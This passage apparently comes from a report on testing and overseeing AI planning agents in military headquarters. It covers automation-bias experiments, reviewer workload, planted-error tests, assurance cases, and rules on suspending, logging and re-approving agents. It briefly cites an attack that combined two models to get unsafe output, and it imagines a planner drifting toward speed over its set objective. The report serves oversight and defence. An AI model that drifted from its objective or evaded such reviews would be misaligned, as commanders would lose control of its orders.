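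Richard and colleagues survey research on how people supervise machines. This research suggests that the officer needs an accurate picture of what the system is doing and will do next, the authority to stop it, enough time, and a manageable number of things to watch.

Reviewers need accurate information, time to check each order, and the knowledge that they can stop it. Review can fail if any one of these is missing. For example, at 05:20 the map may show the northern bridge as clear of charges because the agent guessed that it was, and even an attentive officer will then approve a crossing that should not happen. A captain may see the mistake but believe that only the colonel can stop an order. Or the captain may have eleven other orders on the screen and too little time to check this one.

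Time is the easiest of the four to work out. Suppose the agent announces that it will send tanks onto the bridge in five minutes. The captain takes one minute to notice the message, three to ask the engineers about the charges, one to decide and one to reach the tanks by radio. That makes six minutes, so the tanks are already on the bridge. A test team should measure these times in exercises and make the review window long enough for the slow cases, since officers will be slowest when the most is happening.

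Having the best officer on watch does not fully make up for having little time to intervene. When people supervised remote machines, or several at once, the time available was among the strongest predictors of a successful takeover, and it often mattered more than experience. Richard and colleagues also report that more automation usually improves routine performance but makes recovery worse when the automation fails. People who only monitor the system notice failures later, and then have to work out what is happening before they can act. One response is to have the watch officer write some of the orders throughout the night, which slows the work slightly but keeps the officer up to date on the battle.

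Explanations from the AI can help, but they can also make reviewers rely on it too much, especially when the explanations are hard to read or only make the advice sound plausible. For the captain at the bridge, "engineers reported the last charge removed at 05:12" is more useful than a paragraph of reasoning, because the captain can call the engineers and check.

### Experiments on automation bias

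Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, and it can be just as deadly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

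In their own experiment, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, had seven or ten seconds to decide from three features whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

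In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, whether the AI was right or wrong, compared with 9.0% for the public. For trials in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model estimates rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. They think military education may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it.

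They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably misleading, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. The count of rejections appears to include people who had nothing to switch because their first answer already matched the advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should be about 519 easier rounds with advice in all, and the analysis has 516.

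Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%), although its advice was no more accurate. If a headquarters overstates the reliability of its AI commander when briefing the officers who review it, they may become less careful.

The largest military experiment found the opposite of automation bias. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes how he, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross asked Israeli military personnel whether to approve strikes. Participants approved more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The 2,015 participants used a close replica of a real targeting system, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier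 on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). More detailed information closed the gap in approval between the two sources, which is an improvement only if the recommendations deserve approval. The study is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine, but weaker evidence about whether they would catch its mistakes, because a sceptical officer can still approve a bad strike.

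In an Australian experiment, simulated AI advice had no significant effect on whether trainee officers correctly decided when to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees short clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot only if they saw hostile intent. Some clips carried correct or incorrect labels that imitated an AI's. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and the trainees could usually see for themselves what the stranger was holding. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

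Radiologists did much worse in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

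The most likely reason for the difference is that the radiologists had to interpret unclear evidence after a run of good suggestions had given them reason to trust the system. An officer reviewing a brigade plan is in a similar position. Nobody can tell from a screen whether the reserve is strong enough, and a good AI commander will have been right many times before. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. Improving the AI commander may therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

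High stakes do not reliably protect against errors either. The Israeli participants became warier of AI as the expected harm rose, but in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a civilian experiment, people facing higher stakes tended to defer more to wrong advice. Those who deliberated longer resisted wrong advice better but also rejected more good advice.

A second reviewer helps less than expected if both reviewers look at the same screen. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes flight crews who received wrong automated cues. These crews followed the cues more often than crews with paper checklists did, and they talked less to each other before deciding. Reviewers, like the expert raters, should therefore each record a verdict before they talk to each other.

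Officers may also catch more errors if they write down their own choice before they see the AI's. The West Point participants had to do this, which may be one reason so few followed wrong advice. Because everyone did it, the experiment can't show how much it helped. A headquarters could find out by having half its reviewers choose first and the other half see the AI's proposal first.

### Working out the review load

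At the rate that the U.S. Department of War reported for DASH 2, one tool produces 6,000 options an hour, or 300 per problem. If an officer spends only 30 seconds on each, the checking takes

$$6{,}000 \times 30\ \text{seconds} = 180{,}000\ \text{seconds} = 50\ \text{hours}$$

At 30 seconds per option, one officer could read 120 options in an hour, or 2% of the 6,000 that one tool produces. Keeping up with the tool would require 50 officers working without a break. Thirty seconds may be enough to check which aircraft attacks which target, but not to check a brigade plan. At the 20 minutes per plan allowed in the rating study for the bridges, reviewing the same output would take 2,000 hours.

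There are four main remedies, and each lets different errors through:

| Remedy | For 300 options on the bridges | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer options | The agent shows its best three | Errors in how the agent scores plans, and the loss of a better plan that nobody saw |
| Automatic checks of restrictions | A program removes every plan with an aim point within 600 metres of the hospital | Anything nobody wrote a rule for, and plans based on a wrong map |
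| Random sampling | An officer reads 30 | Most rare errors |
| Ranking by consequence | Officers start with plans that fire near civilians or commit the reserve | Serious errors in orders that look minor |

Sampling is the easiest remedy to overrate. It gives a good estimate of how often the agent goes wrong, but it will probably miss any particular bad order. If five of the 300 plans contain a fatal error, a random sample of 30 has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. If only one plan does, the chance is 10%.

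Automatic checks give the most benefit for the effort, because a program can apply them to every option in seconds. But they are reliable only when their assumptions hold. The 600-metre rule is based on shells straying by up to 100 metres. If the guns run out of ammunition and the agent switches to rockets that stray by up to 300 metres, a plan to aim 650 metres from the hospital would still pass the check, even though a rocket could land 350 metres away from it.

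Last-minute substitutions are easy to miss. In a scenario from *AI Decision Support Systems*, by the think tank IAPS, an analyst has chosen a target, which then prepares to move. The analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft already in the area, and the system offers a weapon with a larger blast radius. The output shows the change and an updated damage estimate, but an analyst in a hurry could still mistake this option for the earlier one. A review screen should show what has changed since the last version, and a larger blast radius should cancel any earlier approval.

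The remedies work best together. Software removes plans that break a restriction and merges those that differ only in detail. The agent then presents three substantially different options for each problem, with the consequential parts marked, and an officer later samples the discarded plans to check whether good ones are being lost. Twenty problems an hour still produce 60 options. One officer can review them at a minute each, but if each takes five minutes, the headquarters needs five officers or has to reduce the number of problems.

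### Measuring the reviewer

Most headquarters will readily know what share of recommendations their officers approve. Richard and colleagues explain that this figure is ambiguous because it rises both when a system gets more reliable and when approving becomes a habit. Suppose two headquarters each approve 980 proposals out of 1,000. In the first, the agent produced 20 defective proposals and the officers rejected them all. In the second, it produced 200 and the officers rejected only 20 of them. Both have an approval rate of 98%, but the second has sent out 180 defective orders.

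To tell them apart, a test team needs proposals with known defects, so it puts one error in each of several sound plans and mixes them in with the reviewers' ordinary work. The best errors to plant are ones the agent made in simulation, because invented errors may be too obvious. In the bridge example, one plan might send the second wave of tanks without fuel, and another might treat an unconfirmed report about the hospital as fact.

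Suppose officers reject 28 of 40 planted defective plans. Their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. If 50 of the agent's next 1,000 proposals are defective in similar ways, the officers will approve about 15 of them, with a range of 9 to 23 based on that interval. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors were in the 12 planted plans they missed.

The team must also count how many sound plans the officers reject, because an officer who rejects everything catches every error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice), and a reviewer can do both. The officers' reasons also matter, because an officer who rejects a plan that lacks fuel on the grounds that the reserve looks badly placed has missed the fuel error.

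The number of errors to plant is a compromise. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones. This mix was meant to include enough errors to measure over-reliance without destroying trust in the system. But when a quarter of recommendations are wrong, people soon learn to look for errors, and a real AI commander may be wrong only once in a hundred proposals. Some planted plans should therefore appear singly, during long, otherwise uneventful shifts, because the catch rate on those shifts is a better guide to real operations. The software must never send a planted plan to the units, even if the officer approves it.

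A force has to run this test with its own officers and its own tool, because results from elsewhere vary so widely. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time even when they were demonstrably wrong, at least seven times the cadets' rate. Somebody also has to keep the records, and *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that units appoint an officer for responsible AI to document both system flaws and user mistakes.

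### The dispute over machine speed

In 2026 the argument about human review moved from theory to a real campaign. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury against Iran, through Palantir's targeting and data platform, Maven Smart System. Work that had taken hours or days reportedly took minutes. Lacey puts the total at more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a strike, since many teams worked at once. By June, Tucker (2026) had reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that the next tool was supposed to be faster still.

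Critics say that human review at this pace is nominal. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that AI pushes parts of the judgement deeper into the system, as when an agent decides which targets an officer can choose from.

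The critics' best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. CIGI's *AI at War* summarises a report by +972 Magazine and Local Call that officers often approved its suggestions in under 20 seconds, despite an error rate of 10%. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions within seconds are probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept.

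A commander who accepts a 10% error rate for 37,000 people accepts about 3,700 errors, even if every officer follows the rules perfectly. If these figures are right, the example is hardly reassuring for those who want to govern AI through limits set beforehand. In this case, the limit matters more than any single approval and needs at least as much scrutiny.

Lacey and others nevertheless think intent and limits set in advance are the only form of control that can keep up. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants armed forces to treat agents as subordinates, qualify them on real missions, and trust them according to how they perform when cut off from their commander. The human commander has to own all the risk, because an agent can't answer for its actions as a person can. Nichols's experience comes from a home project in which dozens of agents look for underpriced computer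 hardware, where a mistake costs some money.

Qualification is also difficult. Nichols mentions that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a task that takes a person ten seconds, so success at hard tasks does not guarantee success at easy ones. By the formula for clean runs, six successes in six attempts are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%.

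Each side has a good case, but for different decisions. Banning aiming near the hospital is a human judgement, which an officer can make calmly the day before and a program can enforce instantly. But nobody can write rules in advance for every situation. If an ambulance convoy starts unloading crates beside the southern bridge, for example, somebody has to find out what is in them.

Such cases may be few enough to review properly. If the agent issues 400 orders in a night and six involve fire within a kilometre of the hospital, one officer can review those six in an hour, at ten minutes each. The critics are right about campaigns with hundreds of consequential decisions. There, a commander who wants real review has to cap the rate. Four officers who need ten minutes per target can check 24 an hour. Any further targets have to wait, and some will escape. Lacey would answer that an enemy without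 a cap will win. That is possible where seconds decide the fight, as in air defence, but much less convincing when the target can't be moved, such as a bridge.

A cap also addresses the total destruction caused by lawful strikes, which better review cannot. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armies have held back partly because they could find only so many targets. In his example, humans find 100 targets a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, about 180 times as many. Even if every strike passed a careful legal review, the total destruction could be far greater. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest, among other things, presuming an AI-assisted strike unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky says the argument about total destruction is theoretical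 and that nobody yet knows whether armies without these systems would destroy much less.

### Keeping commanders' own judgement

Review depends on officers who could have made the plan themselves, and relying on AI may leave fewer of them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders learn to read a confused battle quickly through repeated practice, which they lose when they mostly approve a machine's reading. They add that if many headquarters use similar models, they may share blind spots. A neighbouring brigade's staff might once have noticed that a plan ignored the demolition charges, but may now miss them too. Dobos and colleagues describe a related worry about moral deskilling, in which soldiers who leave hard ethical choices to a machine gradually become worse at making them.

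These arguments are plausible but largely untested on officers. A force could test them with little effort by having each staff plan an operation without AI every few months and asking experts to rate the plans without knowing when they were written. If the plans get worse as use of the AI grows, the worry is justified.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat would also make commanders write down their reasoning for later audit, appoint people to challenge it, and keep a way of working without the AI. At the bridges, the brigade's staff could rehearse taking over from the agent at 05:20 with a paper map and a radio, and time how long it takes to get the next correct order to the engineers.

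## Deciding whether the system may be used, and for how long

A test team can report how often the bridges planner goes wrong and how many of its errors the officers catch, but someone else has to decide whether those figures are good enough for a real attack. Richard and colleagues separate testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which compares the data with stated criteria, and from the decision to field the system. That decision usually belongs to an official outside the test organisation, who weighs the evaluation against military need, cost and time. Separating these jobs protects the criteria, because a team that had to deliver the planner by spring could otherwise lower a pass mark instead of reporting a failure.

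The official needs an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, the evidence for them, and an argument linking the two. For example, the claim might be that the planner will keep to the hospital limit next month, and the evidence that it did so in 200 simulated missions. The argument is the reasoning for why those missions support the claim about next month. Richard and colleagues worry most about files that have plenty of claims and evidence but no examined argument, since such a file can satisfy every procedure without justifying the decision.

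### From a simulated river to a real one

A test covers one version of a system, under certain conditions, in a sample of situations and with chosen measures. Its results support a claim about real operations only if all four match those operations closely enough. The bridges planner may start each test with an empty memory but enter the real battle with three weeks of another operation in it. Simulated reports may arrive within a minute, while real ones arrive late, twice or not at all. The tests may never have put refugees on the bridge, and the score may not have measured whether the engineers would be fit to clear another bridge the next day.

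Winning a wargame is even weaker evidence, because the result also depends on the opponent and the umpire. A planner that beats human staffs in 15 games out of 20 is probably the better player of that game, but those wins don't show how often it would endanger a hospital in a real town.

Running more simulations does little to close this gap. Suppose 90% of real missions resemble the tested ones and 10% do not. After 200 clean runs, the breach rate in the familiar missions could still be 1.5%. Nothing is known about the unfamiliar ones, so a cautious official assumes a breach in all of them:

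$$0.9 \times 1.5\% + 0.1 \times 100\% \approx 11.4\%$$

With 3,000 clean runs, the total falls only to 10.1%. If the staff instead recognises nine out of ten unfamiliar missions and plans those without the AI, it falls to about 2.4%. The 100% assumption is deliberately harsh, and nobody knows the true share of unfamiliar missions. Even so, past a certain point, learning to recognise unsuitable missions reduces the risk more than further runs do.

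The team can also check the simulation against real activity. If engineers on exercise take 90 minutes to clear dummy charges at night and the simulator allows 60, the team should correct the simulator and repeat every run that depended on the clearance time. The planner can then produce plans alongside a staff in a live exercise, without anyone using them. Later, the staff can use its plans in an exercise, and after that for low-risk work in an operation, such as moving supplies behind the front.

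American rules also require an official to accredit a simulation, which means certifying it as acceptable for a specific purpose, under the procedure in Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61. The purpose matters because it determines which simplifications are acceptable. A simulator built to train staffs in river crossings might let every shell land exactly where the guns aim, which does the trainees little harm. In a test of the hospital limit, the same simplification would hide every breach caused by shells landing off target.

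### An assurance case for the bridges planner

No amount of testing could support the claim that the planner is safe. A claim that testing can support has to be much narrower:

| Part | Bridges planner |
|---|---|
| Claim | Until 31 March, when version 4 plans a brigade attack across a river in the northern sector, the staff will see no plan that aims a gun or mortar within 600 metres of a hospital on the brigade's map |
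| Evidence | In 400 simulated missions, the agent wrote 12 forbidden plans and a separate program blocked all 12. The program also blocked 3,000 forbidden plans that testers wrote |
| Argument | The program uses the same map and plan format in the field as in the tests, and every plan has to pass through it to reach the staff |
| Remaining doubt | The map may omit a hospital that moved yesterday, and an officer may edit a plan after the program has checked it |

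The agent wrote a forbidden plan in about 3% of missions. The program blocked all 3,000 of the testers' forbidden plans, so its miss rate is probably below 0.1%. If those plans resemble the agent's, a forbidden plan should reach the staff in fewer than about one mission in 33,000 (3% × 0.1% = 0.003%). But this calculation leaves out hospitals missing from the map, which would make the agent and the program fail together. Having an intelligence officer check the hospitals' locations every six hours would therefore help more than testing the program on another thousand plans.

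Someone who did not write the case should try to find flaws in its argument. If this reviewer discovers that the planner can also message an artillery battery directly, the claim that every plan passes through the program is false, however well the program did in its tests. The team then has to remove the link to the battery or withdraw the claim.

The case covers only the hospital limit, and only for guns and mortars. A planner could always respect that limit and still send the engineers forward without protection, so the team needs separate claims for the other parts of the intent. It also needs a claim about the officers who approve the orders, supported by the share of planted errors they catch.

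### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues examined whether established test methods can support arguments of this kind. They drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then worked out what the methods take for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them:

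| Assumption | How the bridges planner could break it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so a sample can stand for the rest | Two orders each move one company, but one of them leaves the engineers exposed |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The planner chooses which drone feeds and databases to consult |
| The connected systems stay the same | Division adds a weather service in the second week |
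| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | The planner's notes from one run influence the next |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memories of last week's crossing alter today's plan, though the software is identical |
| The objective stays fixed | After several rushed missions, the planner puts speed ahead of saving the bridges |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | The fuel agent and the artillery agent both plan to use the same road at 04:00 |
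| A human can supervise the system | The planner changes forty orders while the captain checks one |

The fifth row matters most for how long a permission should last. Armed forces normally retest a system when its version number changes, but an agent's memory can change its behaviour while the version number stays the same. Clearing the memory after every mission would return the system to the condition in which it was tested, but would also erase anything useful the planner had learned about the river and the enemy.

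The assumption about parts and wholes has some experimental evidence against it. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which attackers got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attack was deliberate, so the rate is weak evidence of how often cooperating staff agents would fail by accident. They also cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. A developer who adds a second agent to check the first should therefore have to show that the pair does better than the first alone.

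### Ten narrower claims

From the first seven assumptions, Richard and colleagues derive ten claims that testers might still be able to support:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What stays doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one stated role and setting | Missions sampled from a written description of both | An enemy will look for conditions that the description missed |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if its result looks fine | Checks of each step and tool call | Open-ended judgements have no complete answer key |
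| Software checks dangerous actions before they take effect | Formal rules applied when the agent's output becomes an action | Broad goals are hard to turn into rules |
| Testers can tell a change in behaviour from normal variation | Many runs from the same starting state | Averages can hide severe instability in particular cases |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Replays with altered memory | Replays reproduce only what the log recorded |
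| Corrections reach everything that depends on the old information in time | A false report that testers plant, withdraw and trace | Harm can occur before the last copy changes |
| Tests of the assembled system confirm the tests of its parts | The same missions with different teams of agents | Each added agent greatly increases the combinations to test |
| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Ordinary language has no fixed format to check against |
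| Testers can trace a failure to its source | Known faults inserted at each handover | A well-formed message can still be wrong |
| Testers can detect behaviour that arises only in the group | Long-term monitoring of the whole group | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

Suppose a false report that the hospital has been evacuated arrives at 02:00, and the staff withdraws it at 03:00. By then the artillery agent may have copied it into a summary, and the fuel agent may have planned a route based on that summary. Deleting the original report corrects neither the summary nor the route. A test team can plant such a report in simulation and measure how long the last plan that depends on it remains in use.

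All ten claims depend on methods that are still maturing. Many of these methods are described only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and found their interviewees through personal contacts. They also read only public documents, so secret programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Their list is a good guide to what an assurance case should cover, but it doesn't measure how misleading ordinary tests are.

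They derive no claims for the eighth assumption, human supervision, which is the largest gap. They explain that the evidence would have to come from experiments on people, which their collection of practices did not include. They add that nobody can judge whether officers rely on a system too much without first measuring how well it performs. The gap is awkward for buyers, because the usual reassurance about military AI is that an officer approves every order.

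### What the official rules require

The best-known rule is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this for urgent military need.

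The bridges planner probably falls outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. However, the directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it finds, tracks or prioritises targets while an operator chooses which to attack, and a planner may do all of that. If approved aim points went straight from the planner to the guns, an official could reasonably treat the planner and guns together as one semi-autonomous weapon. The department's testing rules would then apply, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from review by the three officials, which is the strictest procedure. A planner could therefore propose hundreds of targets an hour without needing that review, as long as an officer made the final choice.

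*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the rule should cover command software as well as drones and missiles. Its proposed definition includes any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would still leave out the bridges planner, because an officer has to approve its fires. But CSIS also expects the change to cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include the planner. Whoever rewrites the rule has to choose between these two scopes.

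The details above come from the January 2023 version of the directive, which may already have been replaced. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A buyer should therefore check which version is in force. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Secretary of Defense how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems.

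Other American requirements apply more clearly to planning tools. The department's AI principles, which the directive reprints, cover all of its AI. They call for well-defined uses, testing within those uses throughout a system's life, and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the June order speeds up adoption but also requires fielded systems to be controllable and to preserve clear lines of accountability. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the defence act for 2026 requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses.

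Australia's coalition partners word their policies in three different ways, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers defence AI in general, including planning tools. NATO's six principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, also apply beyond weapons.

| Rule | Human judgement | Testing | Responsibility |
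|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate levels over the use of force | Realistic tests before fielding and more after changes | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Human involvement that suits the context | Evidence throughout the system's life | Each defence organisation names a senior officer for responsible AI |
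| NATO's principles | Appropriate interaction between people and machines | Tests within well-defined uses throughout the system's life | Clear human responsibility |

These rules leave the hardest decision, what breach rate to accept, to the official. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum breach rate. It also states that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean never engaging a target. A force that wants a numerical limit has to set one itself, preferably before it sees the test results.

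### What is public about Agent Network

Agent Network shows how much of such a case outsiders can see. The Department of War, as the US defence department is now called, described the system on 25 June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. It says the system's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department is developing Agent Network with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, building on work by the companies Palantir and Lumbra. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the project, says it covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

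The department said Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. It promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, on "aggressive timelines". The announcement includes no test results, pass marks or evaluation dates.

Secrecy is a good reason to withhold results that would reveal a weakness to an enemy, but a weaker reason to withhold who approves each use, how long an approval lasts and what would end it. The promise about commanders is also a claim about supervision, for which Richard and colleagues found no ready evidence. An official could support it with figures on how often reviewers catch errors and how long they spend on each option.

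Agents may be built faster than they are tested. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes an unnamed defence intelligence security official who welcomes tools that let people build their own agents, but who called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and thought governing them all would be nearly impossible. This is one person's view, and the official has no direct part in Agent Network. But if a unit connects a home-made agent to an approved planner, the planner's assurance case no longer describes the system in use.

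### When a supplier limits military use

A headquarters can also lose its AI planner because of a dispute with the supplier. In 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in February and March, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

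The June order directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

A supplier may ban a certain job because it knows its model is unreliable for it, and the ban then works like any other operating limit. But a commander can't depend on a planner that a company might alter or withdraw during a battle. The assurance case should therefore record the supplier's limits and who can change the model. The force should also keep a replacement ready and test it separately, because the first model's test results won't apply to it.

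### Conditions attached to the permission

The operating limits should fit on a card that a tired officer can check in seconds. For the bridges planner, the card might allow plans for one brigade, in the northern sector, with guns and mortars only, while reports are less than 15 minutes old. The card also has to list what the staff should do outside those limits. If the radio net fails and reports grow older than 15 minutes, the staff stops accepting new plans and works from the last approved one.

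Some changes should trigger new tests straight away:

| Change | What the team repeats |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All tests of the agent, with the count of clean runs restarted |
| New tool or data source | Tests with false data from that source, and a sample of whole missions |
| Memory carried over from another operation | Paired runs with and without that memory |
| New theatre or a different enemy | The choice of situations, the simulator's data and the expert ratings |
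| New staff or review screen | The test with planted errors |
| An unexplained breach | The tests of the affected claim, after a suspension until someone finds the cause |

Directive 3000.09 has a similar list for autonomous weapons. A substantial change in the algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can require a new senior review. The list does not include memory, but the directive requires monitoring for changes in data inputs and use.

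Retesting everything after each small correction would tempt staffs to hide corrections. Richard and colleagues point to medical devices, where a regulator can approve a limited range of changes in advance. For the bridges, the official might approve map corrections beforehand but not a new source of maps.

To catch undeclared changes, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as approved and replaying a sample of live inputs through it. If, for example, the fielded planner and the frozen copy choose different plans in 9 cases out of 50, while two runs of the frozen copy differ in only 3, the team should find out why. Richard and colleagues call the size of change that should trigger revalidation a primary unresolved issue, so the team has to choose a threshold and record its reasons.

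Small samples also miss rare faults. If a new fault affects 1% of cases, 50 replayed cases have only about a 39% chance of including an affected case. Replaying the same 50 every week adds little, but testing 50 fresh cases a week raises the chance to about 87% after four weeks. An expiry date limits how long an undetected fault can persist if renewal requires new tests.

Permission to use the system should end on a set date unless someone renews it, because a busy headquarters will rarely stop using a tool it likes on its own initiative. If the supplier normally replaces the model every two months, a one-year permission makes little sense. If the permission expires in the middle of an attack, the system should be blocked from new missions but allowed to finish the current one, with an officer approving every order.

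Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that the danger is a confident agent "running without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". The agent should not be able to edit the logbook, which should record the version, memory, inputs, proposals and approvals for every mission. The owner should be a named officer, outside the developer's team, who accepts the remaining doubts in writing and has the authority to stop the system. When that officer changes posts, permission to use the system should lapse until a successor has read and signed the case. The commander stays responsible for the operation throughout.

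Any officer on watch should be able to suspend the planner, but only the owner should be able to restore it. When the planner is suspended, the software must hold every unsent order and give the staff a list of the orders already in force. The staff must then warn everyone who received the planner's output. For example, if the brigade withdraws the planner at 03:00 and abandons the northern bridge, an agent at division may keep sending fuel there because it is using a forecast it copied at midnight. Practising the withdrawal with division would show how long such deliveries continue.
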